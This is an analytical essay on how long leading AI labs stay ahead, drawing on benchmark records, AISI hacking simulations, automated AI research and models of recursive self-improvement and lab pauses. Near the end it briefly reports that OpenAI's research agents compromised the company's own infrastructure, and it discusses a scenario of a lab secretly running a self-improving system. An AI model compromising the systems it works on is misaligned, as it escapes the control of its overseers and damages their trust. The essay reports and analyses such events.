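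Running an older model for longer would not have matched R1's results. On 2024 competition problems, R1 solved 61.8% using an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% using 711 tokens. When DeepSeek ran GPT-4o 16 times on each problem and took the most common answer, the runs used more tokens than R1 but scores hardly improved. Even with 64 attempts per problem, GPT-4o's AIME score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

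The improvement was much smaller when measured across all tasks. On Epoch AI's general index, o1-preview scored 134 and the best of those three earlier models scored 130, a gap half as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. People who compared answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o strongly preferred o1-preview's for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

Reasoning models are a serious problem for Christiano's first premise, more so than the transformer. By 2024 billions of dollars a year were going into language modelling, and many labs were working on competition mathematics in particular. OpenAI noted that recent models did so well on two popular mathematics tests that the tests no longer distinguished between them. Christiano had proposed defining a field by its task, and by that standard this one was crowded, which weakens the reply that long reasoning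 was a new and uncrowded technology. He could more fairly reply that a large gain in mathematics isn't a large gain in AI as a whole.

The short lead fits his view much better. Rivals matched o1-preview in mathematics about two months after the first announcement, and o1 about four months after it. OpenAI's private lead may have been much longer. In November 2023 Reuters reported that some OpenAI staff saw a possible breakthrough in a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics. In July 2024 it reported that the project had been renamed Strawberry, the code name for the work behind o1. If Q* already contained the main idea, OpenAI had it for about a year before anyone else released a comparable model, though outsiders can't tell how well it worked at first.

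OpenAI also kept improving its models while the others caught up. On 20 December 2024, a month before R1, it announced that a new model, o3, had scored 96.7% on the same exam. The version it released on 16 April 2025 scored 91.6%. Three weeks before that release, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 92.0%.

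## How long single labs have stayed ahead

OpenAI's public lead in reasoning models lasted between two and four months, depending on which score counts as catching up. To find out whether that is typical, we can measure other leads in the same way:

1. Choose a test, and a score on it that counts as having the capability.
2. Find the first system to reach that score.
3. Find the first system from a different lab to reach it.
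4. Take the time between the two.

A lab can stay in front for years even if rivals match each of its advances within three months, because they only have to reach the lab's old score, and by then it may have a higher one.

### What public dates and scores hide

Labs often have a model for months before they release it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The gap between two labs' releases is therefore the true lead plus the follower's delay minus the leader's delay. If one lab is four months ahead and releases its model at once, while the other spends six months on testing, the public lead is ten months. If instead the leader waits six months and the follower doesn't wait, the follower releases two months earlier, and outsiders wrongly conclude that it was ahead.

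Test scores can mislead as well. The people who run a test may correct its questions, so old and new scores no longer measure the same thing. Scores also depend on the harness, the software that presents the test to a model and controls what the model can remember from one step to the next.

An average over many tasks can hide a large lead on one of them. For instance, a general index of language models wouldn't have registered AlphaFold 2. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks, but on software engineering, which is what most of Anthropic's customers pay for, it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167.

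### GPT-3 and its slow followers

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 on 28 May 2020. The first company to offer a model with similar results in English seems to have been AI21 Labs in Israel, which released Jurassic-1 on 11 August 2021, making OpenAI's lead about 14 months. Measured by model size, the lead was 11 months, because Huawei announced a model with 200 billion parameters in April 2021. Size is a poor measure here, though, because Huawei trained its model on Chinese text, and on much less text than OpenAI used.

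DeepMind's Gopher did better than GPT-3 on most of the tests DeepMind reported. DeepMind trained it in November and December 2020 but didn't publish it until December 2021, 18 months after OpenAI published GPT-3. In private, DeepMind was behind by about seven months, plus however long OpenAI had GPT-3 before publishing it.

In the search model's terms, GPT-3's visible value was low even after OpenAI had demonstrated it, which helps explain why other labs were slow. Many researchers doubted that larger language models would keep getting more useful, and GPT-3 earned very little at first. Secrecy doesn't explain the delay, since the paper gave GPT-3's size, design and main sources of data. Money doesn't explain it well either, since outside estimates put the computing cost of the final training run at about $5 million, which Google or Meta could easily have paid.

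Such models were also hard to build, and most labs had never trained anything so large. Meta released its own version in May 2022, after hardware failures had forced its engineers to restart the training at least 35 times in two months.

This history fits Christiano's view that language modelling wasn't yet crowded in 2021. It fits less well with the idea that rivals copy an advance as soon as they can see it, because rivals had both the product and the method for making it, and still took more than a year to copy it.

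Epoch AI's index doesn't cover models from before 2023. Based on provisional scores, Epoch thinks long leads were unlikely in those earlier years. GPT-3's lead might therefore look shorter on a broader measure than it does in a comparison with similar models.

### GPT-4's year at the top

The ECI is the best public record of leads since then. Epoch AI builds it by linking more than 50 benchmarks, because a single benchmark can't cover the whole period. Most saturate within one to three years, meaning that the leading models all score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish them.

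The index gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. It predicts that the model will score 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))) on the benchmark, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI chooses all the values together to fit the known scores as closely as possible. The index can compare two models that have never taken the same test if other models have taken both of their tests. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

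GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 and stayed at the top for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. No model has led for as long since. GPT-4 is the clearest case in the history of language models of a jump made by only one lab. Two months after its release, Google's best model, PaLM 2, was still 11 points behind. Google would have needed nearly two years to close that gap at the leading models' average pace in that period, which was 6 points a year. It closed the gap in one year, with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024.

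GPT-4 was harder to copy than GPT-3. By outside estimates it took about 70 times as much computing power to train, and OpenAI had stopped publishing its methods. OpenAI also helped make the lead look long by releasing nothing that scored higher that year.

The length of GPT-4's lead is uncertain at both ends. OpenAI had the model seven months before the public did. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 and claimed that it beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks. That would cut the lead to about nine months, but Epoch AI's September 2026 table has no score for Gemini Ultra. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by only 0.3 points, and the 90% confidence interval for each model is more than six points wide. If the lead ended only when a rival scored at least three points higher, it lasted 15 months, until Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024.

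### Seven weeks or three months

After GPT-4, the leading model changed quickly. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026. They held first place for a median of about seven weeks, and o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

Epoch AI's seven-week figure is for how long a model now stays in first place, and a lab can lead for longer by replacing its own model. OpenAI did this in eight of the 17 changes in Epoch AI's September table. From the release of OpenAI's first reasoning models on 12 September 2024 until the release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, OpenAI was in first place for all but 39 of 635 days, and Google led for those 39.

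The procedure at the start of this section gives a different answer. For each of the 17 records in the September table, it finds the first model from another lab that matched or beat the score. The median wait for that model is 86 days, and the waits range from 16 to 216 days.

The longest wait, for a match to o3, depends on a tiny difference in scores. xAI's Grok 4 came out 84 days after o3 but scored 0.15 points lower, so it doesn't count as a match, and the wait continues until Gemini 3 Pro. In Epoch AI's earlier table, o3 and Grok 4 have the same score. The median is less sensitive to small differences. Counting scores within 0.2 points as equal lowers it only to 84 days.

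The waits also vary widely. OpenAI set 12 of the 17 records, and other labs took a median of 104 days to match them. Anthropic and Google set the other five, and OpenAI was the first to match each one, after a median of 40 days. This is partly because OpenAI sells versions of its models that use far more computing power on each answer, and five of its 12 records came from these. The comparison also leaves out models that labs kept to themselves or shared with only a few customers. For example, the index doesn't score Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had in April 2026, during one of OpenAI's long spells in first place.

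These numbers fit a race between a few unequal labs better than they fit a crowded field. The average wait for a rival to match a new record was 88 days. In the race model, four equal rivals would produce that average if each took about a year to match a record, whether by discovery or by copying. But the 17 waits aren't independent, since Gemini 3 Pro ended four of them on the same day.

If more investment shortened leads, they should have kept getting shorter as spending rose. They fell sharply after GPT-4, but there is no sign of a further fall. The median lead was 78 days for records set in 2024, 103 days for 2025 and 91 days for the first half of 2026. There are too few records for these differences to mean much, but leads stayed about the same while the leading labs' spending multiplied.

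### Small margins at the top

A change of leader shows little about the size of the lead. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, or about one point every 26 days. At that rate, Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 equals about seven weeks of progress.

Many margins are too small to mean anything. GPT-5.5 Pro is 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 in Epoch AI's earlier table but 0.8 points behind it in the September table, although neither model changed in the meantime. Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so new results can slightly shift the scores of old models. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer statistical method that estimates the uncertainty better and allows direct comparisons between two models.

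By late November 2026, Anthropic had caught up again. The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Epoch AI rates OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Fable. If the new Astra scores at least as high as the September version, Anthropic took at most 12 weeks to match the September version.

A separate index from the company Artificial Analysis shows similar turnover. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November. But thezvi points out that Fable leads only on its most expensive setting. One setting lower, the leading models tie at 62.

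### Hacking

Leads on single capabilities can be longer or shorter than these averages. In 2026 AISI tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts in April.

GPT-5.5 soon finished in two of ten attempts. Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview in April and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so Anthropic's lead was at most 22 days by release date. AISI published the GPT-5.5 result a week later. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) noted that people defending computer systems had expected a longer head start, and that GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on a range of shorter hacking tasks.

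OpenAI can't have copied Mythos Preview in three weeks, because training and testing a model of this size takes much longer. The two labs must have been working towards similar abilities at the same time, though not necessarily on hacking specifically, since general improvements in coding and long tasks also make a model better at hacking. This is better evidence of parallel progress than most of the cases so far.

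AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same attack in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished it in three. With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by this much at least a quarter of the time. But the newer version also finished AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Anthropic's lead lasted three weeks if we judge by the first simulation, but it was still ahead in May if we judge by Cooling Tower.

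AISI also notes that a lab's abilities can improve noticeably between releases, as they did between the two versions of Mythos Preview with the same name, which makes leads harder to date. Spending matters too, because AISI found that a model gets further in the attack when it can generate more text while working on it, and that even the best models hadn't reached a limit.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, which people can generally do. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI models scored below 1%. The foundation then scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% on 24 July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on 3 September. Anthropic therefore passed the 30% mark 41 days before OpenAI.

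ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9%, the number most people heard, with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations.

OpenAI had already tripled the score of its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same two features, as it reported in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's own harness.

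The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol used the generous Provider Adapter harness for Astra and the strict Standard harness for Sol. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even without reasoning. On the Standard harness, OpenAI roughly doubled the previous record, Opus 5's 30.2%, in six weeks. That is a very large gain, but smaller than the more than threefold increase suggested by comparing 30.2% with 99.9%.

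It is unclear how long Astra's lead lasted. A lab can appear to be behind only because nobody has published a score for its best model. Claude Fable 5 had been available since June but had no published result when Astra came out, as Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted at the time. By late November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the Standard harness and 100% on the Provider Adapter, so the Provider Adapter can't measure further progress.

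### Mathematics

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, have also risen sharply. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98%. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because Epoch AI found errors in the problems and issued a corrected set of 43 in June 2026. But the corrections can't plausibly account for most of the increase.

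Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated. Rivals can now match Astra's score at best, so we can use the test to see when another lab reaches this level, but not how far ahead OpenAI is by then.

OpenAI was already further ahead than Astra's score showed. On 8 September, five days after it began releasing Astra, it announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down had been an open question for about 90 years, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* says the proof came from an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the effort began on 1 September,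 two days before Astra's release began.

The result also took a lot of computing power. OpenAI said that around 10,000 agents, all copies of the model, worked together for 88 hours, which is about 100 years of running time for a single agent. A rival with an equally good model but much less computing power might not have found the proof.

OpenAI announced the result before publishing the proof, then released a paper and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that producing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours, and that OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize. A computer can confirm that the conclusion follows, but mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

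There was nearly a second discoverer. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on related problems. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Buckmaster accused OpenAI of improper conduct and hurriedly published the pair's results, which also came with Lean versions. The dispute concerns unpublished research, so the episode can't count as an independent discovery by two groups until somebody establishes who knew what and when.

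On 6 October OpenAI published another 722 mathematics manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Many have Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, so not all 722 can be counted as established theorems.

Outsiders can't tell whether a rival has a model as good as OpenAI's, because they couldn't test OpenAI's model and other labs can't independently solve a problem once its solution is public. The procedure needs a test that more than one lab can take. Mathematicians could write new problems, keep them secret and give them to each lab's best internal model with the same computing budget. That would also remove the uncertainty over release dates.

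### The leads side by side

| Capability | First lab | Second lab | Lead | Still open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's level in English | OpenAI, 28 May 2020 | AI21 Labs, 11 August 2021 | 14 months | No |
| GPT-4's ECI score | OpenAI, 14 March 2023 | Anthropic, 29 February 2024 | 352 days | No |
| The next 17 ECI records | OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, February 2024 to June 2026 | Various | Median 86 days | No |
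| GPT-6 Astra's ECI score | OpenAI, 3 September 2026 | Anthropic, by late November | 12 weeks at most | Probably not |
| Finishing AISI's 32-step attack | Anthropic, April 2026 | OpenAI, 23 April 2026 | 22 days at most | No |
| Finishing AISI's second simulation | Anthropic, May 2026 | None by May | Unknown | Open in May |
| 30% on ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Anthropic, 24 July 2026 | OpenAI, 3 September 2026 | 41 days | No |
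| 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | OpenAI, 3 September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear |
| 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | OpenAI, September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear |
| OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model | OpenAI, 8 September 2026 | No shared test | Unknown | Unclear |

The leads from 2026 that have ended were shorter than those of GPT-3 and GPT-4, partly because longer leads from that year may not have ended yet. Averaging only the leads that have ended leaves out the ones that might turn out to be long. The mathematics model's lead is the most important of these, because OpenAI described the model as a "step-function improvement on many benchmarks" and was still training it in September.

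## What automated AI research does to a lead

How much a lead matters depends on how far a lab can get before the next one catches up. If two labs follow the same path and one is a fixed time behind, the gap in capability equals the length of the lead times the rate of progress. The median time a model now spends in first place is seven weeks. At the ECI's recent pace of about 14 points a year, a seven-week lead is a gap of about 2 points. If progress ran three times as fast, the same lead would be a gap of about 6 points, which is most of the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

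The lead may not stay at seven weeks, though. If both labs triple their speed on the same day, perhaps because they start using the same new tool, the gap stays at 2 points, but the follower now needs only a little over two weeks to reach the leader's score from that day. If each lab instead triples its speed only when its own models reach a certain score, the leader gets there first and runs at triple speed for seven weeks before the follower speeds up. By then the gap has grown to about 6 points, and it stays there, with the follower still seven weeks behind.

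Forecasters surveyed in August 2025 thought growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, was unlikely to triple by 2029. The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster gave 8%, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Both groups answered before most of the evidence below existed.

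### The time between slow and fast self-improvement

Christiano guessed that the time an AI needs for explosive self-improvement halves each year. If so, a system that needs a month comes about five years before one that needs a day. That is long enough for several labs to build the slower system, so the first lab to build the faster one should have rivals close behind.

Yudkowsky doubted that an AI that needs two years to do its work would clearly appear more than two years before one that needs two hours. If the gap is only one year, the fast system overtakes the slow one when the slow one is halfway done, and the lab that built the slow one gains little from having started first.

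He accepted Cotra's summary that AI could go from below human ability to above it in two hours in the middle of such a process, or in a couple of years if it was more like scaling up AlphaGo. But he thought AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come only a month before AI that is great at it. If so, a lab with a seven-week lead could go through the whole change before its nearest rival began. Over Christiano's five years, several labs would go through it at the same time.

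Even on Christiano's path, a short lead can become important near the end. The fastest takeoff he found plausible has AI output doubling once a year until AI systems take over the research, after which the next doublings take six months, three months and so on. At that rate the doublings would all be over within a year of the handover. Suppose a follower stays exactly seven weeks behind on this path:

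| Time left on the leader's path | Leader's output compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.5 times |
| 7 weeks | 2 times |
| 1 week | 8 times |

A physical limit would stop the doublings before the time ran out, and Christiano also thought this scenario unlikely. He expected people and AI together to make faster progress than AI alone, which would make the handover from people to AI more gradual. Still, in this example nobody makes a jump that the others don't share, and the lead never gets longer.

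### A crowd inside one lab

The crowded-field argument relies on many groups searching for the same thing. Automated researchers let one lab add searchers even if no other lab does. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. Copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas, so these agents don't amount to 30,000 independent searchers, but they can test far more of those ideas than Anthropic's staff could alone.

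In the earlier race model, five equal labs each make an advance every two years. Without copying, the winner leads by six months on average and makes an average of a quarter of a further advance in that time. If automation makes one lab ten times faster, its average lead when it wins is still six months, because the other four are no faster than before, but it makes two and a half further advances in that time. If all five become ten times faster, the average lead falls to under three weeks, and the winner again makes a quarter of a further advance during it.

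Automation favours the leading lab only if labs have unequal access to it. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported heavy use of research agents in September 2026, which makes it less likely that one has a large advantage over the other. If their agents learned from much the same text and code, they may propose the same experiments, which could make simultaneous discoveries more common. The agents could also overlook the same ideas.

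Ideas may leak less when AI agents do the research, because an agent can't take a job at a rival. The people who supervise the agents can still leave, but each may know a smaller share of what the lab has tried.

A lead can also help fund further progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models bring in revenue, which buys more chips and data, which produce better models. They think this is already happening at individual companies. But investors still provide much of the money that labs spend, so a follower may be able to keep pace if it persuades investors that it can catch up.

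### What the labs have measured

Anthropic's September index rates how much of its AI research and development Claude does, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports that AL4 work rose from less than 1% of the total in February to 26% in August, and that no area had reached AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic notes that its own models did the rating.

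The index measures who does the work, and the slowest parts of research limit how much the whole can speed up. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large chunks of a task.

Employees estimate a much larger gain. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the true gain was probably somewhat lower. Each engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

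Such surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026), a group that tests AI systems, reviewed an earlier survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the survey revealed little about overall risk. METR criticised its sample size and framing, and said people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Claude is much better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. These speedups depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so they don't carry over to real training runs.

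To test judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked Claude what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude can apparently improve on some bad decisions, but it doesn't yet match a researcher who is making good ones.

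OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced. OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to rise as fast as these figures, because the tasks hardest to automate will become bottlenecks, and computing power may too.

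The ECI shows no matching acceleration so far. Its best score has risen at a fairly steady rate since September 2024, while agents went from minor helpers to doing much of the labs' work. Research done in August can take months to reach a released model, so a recent change would be slow to appear in the index. Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress a lot.

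### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues work out when AI progress would keep speeding up even if labs got no more staff or chips. They multiply three quantities:

1. how much algorithms improve when research effort grows
2. how much research effort grows when models improve
3. how much models improve when algorithms do

If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. They put the first quantity at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. For the third, they estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 ECI points. One extra ECI point would then have to increase research effort by about 15% for the product to reach 1.

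They have almost no direct evidence for the second quantity. They roughly estimate it at 9% a point by spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They think fourfold is very likely too high, and it measures help with people's tasks, which are only part of what research needs. But they expect the benefit per point to be rising as models improve.

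Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% a point, the product is about 0.56. If extra staff improve algorithms by 1%, the better models then add 0.56%, the next round adds 0.32%, and the total improvement approaches 2.3%. Leads could therefore become more valuable well before AI can sustain its own progress. METR made a related criticism of Anthropic's risk report, which it thought had overlooked the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before full automation.

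The estimate is also sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, though they also list an estimate of tenfold. Using the tenfold figure and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which is below their 9%. But research effort may have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. These inputs are too uncertain to rule out that the feedback is already strong enough.

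Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be brief. If training has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI cuts the amount one part needs by a factor of 100, the total falls by only about half because the other part needs as much as before. The first lab to make this improvement would gain a temporary advantage, then slow down while its rivals made the same improvement.

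The acceleration could also be limited to work that a computer can easily check, such as mathematics and some kinds of programming. One lab might then get far ahead in mathematics while the others stayed close in most paid work. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between AI companies could turn into large differences in power, though they don't model how this would happen.

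### Using a model before releasing it

A lab can use a new model for research while its rivals are still using older ones. Anthropic's researchers were already using Mythos Preview when they answered the March poll, the month before the company unveiled it.

Suppose a lab has a model 5 ECI points better than anything its rivals can use, and keeps it private for three months. If each point raises research effort by 9%, the model raises it by about 54%, so those three months are worth about four and a half months with the older model. At 15% a point, they are worth six. The benefit is smaller if rivals have good unreleased models of their own. Once the lab sells the model, engineers elsewhere can use it too, unless the terms of service forbid it.

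In 2021 Yudkowsky imagined an extreme case at DeepMind, which he stressed was only one of many possible paths. The company quietly uses an AI system on a dozen internal experiments, then has the next generation work on improving itself. The resulting system is substantially better at rebuilding AI systems, so DeepMind gives it ten times the computing power while the staff argue about whether to tell an outsider. In this scenario, rivals can't copy the advance or take encouragement from it because they don't know it has happened.

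### Pauses by one lab or several

If the leading lab stops work and the others continue, its lead shrinks by the length of the pause. A lab that is seven weeks ahead will still be five weeks ahead if it stops for two weeks, but about six weeks behind if it stops for three months. Short leads may prevent one company from dominating, but they also leave each company little time to stop and fix a safety problem. When AI advances faster, a company misses more progress in each week it stops.

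Anthropic says a pause by one lab would mostly change which lab is in front. It expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Verification would be hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. A lab that secretly continued could take the lead.

A lab can also pause work on one model without stopping its research. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it restricted its Astra model to more secure systems. Over the next week, the number of chips working on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the number on other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures cover only the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed. They suggest that such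 a pause shortens a lab's lead by less than the length of the pause, at least if what the lab learns from other models carries over to the paused one.

The companies disagreed that September about what to do. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace themselves safely. President Trump called the fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

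If every lab stopped and restarted together, and none used the pause to copy a rival or buy more chips, their leads would stay the same. If only some labs paused, leads could get longer. In the race model without copying, if three of the five equal labs stop, the average lead between the remaining two is two years instead of six months, unless the others start again sooner.
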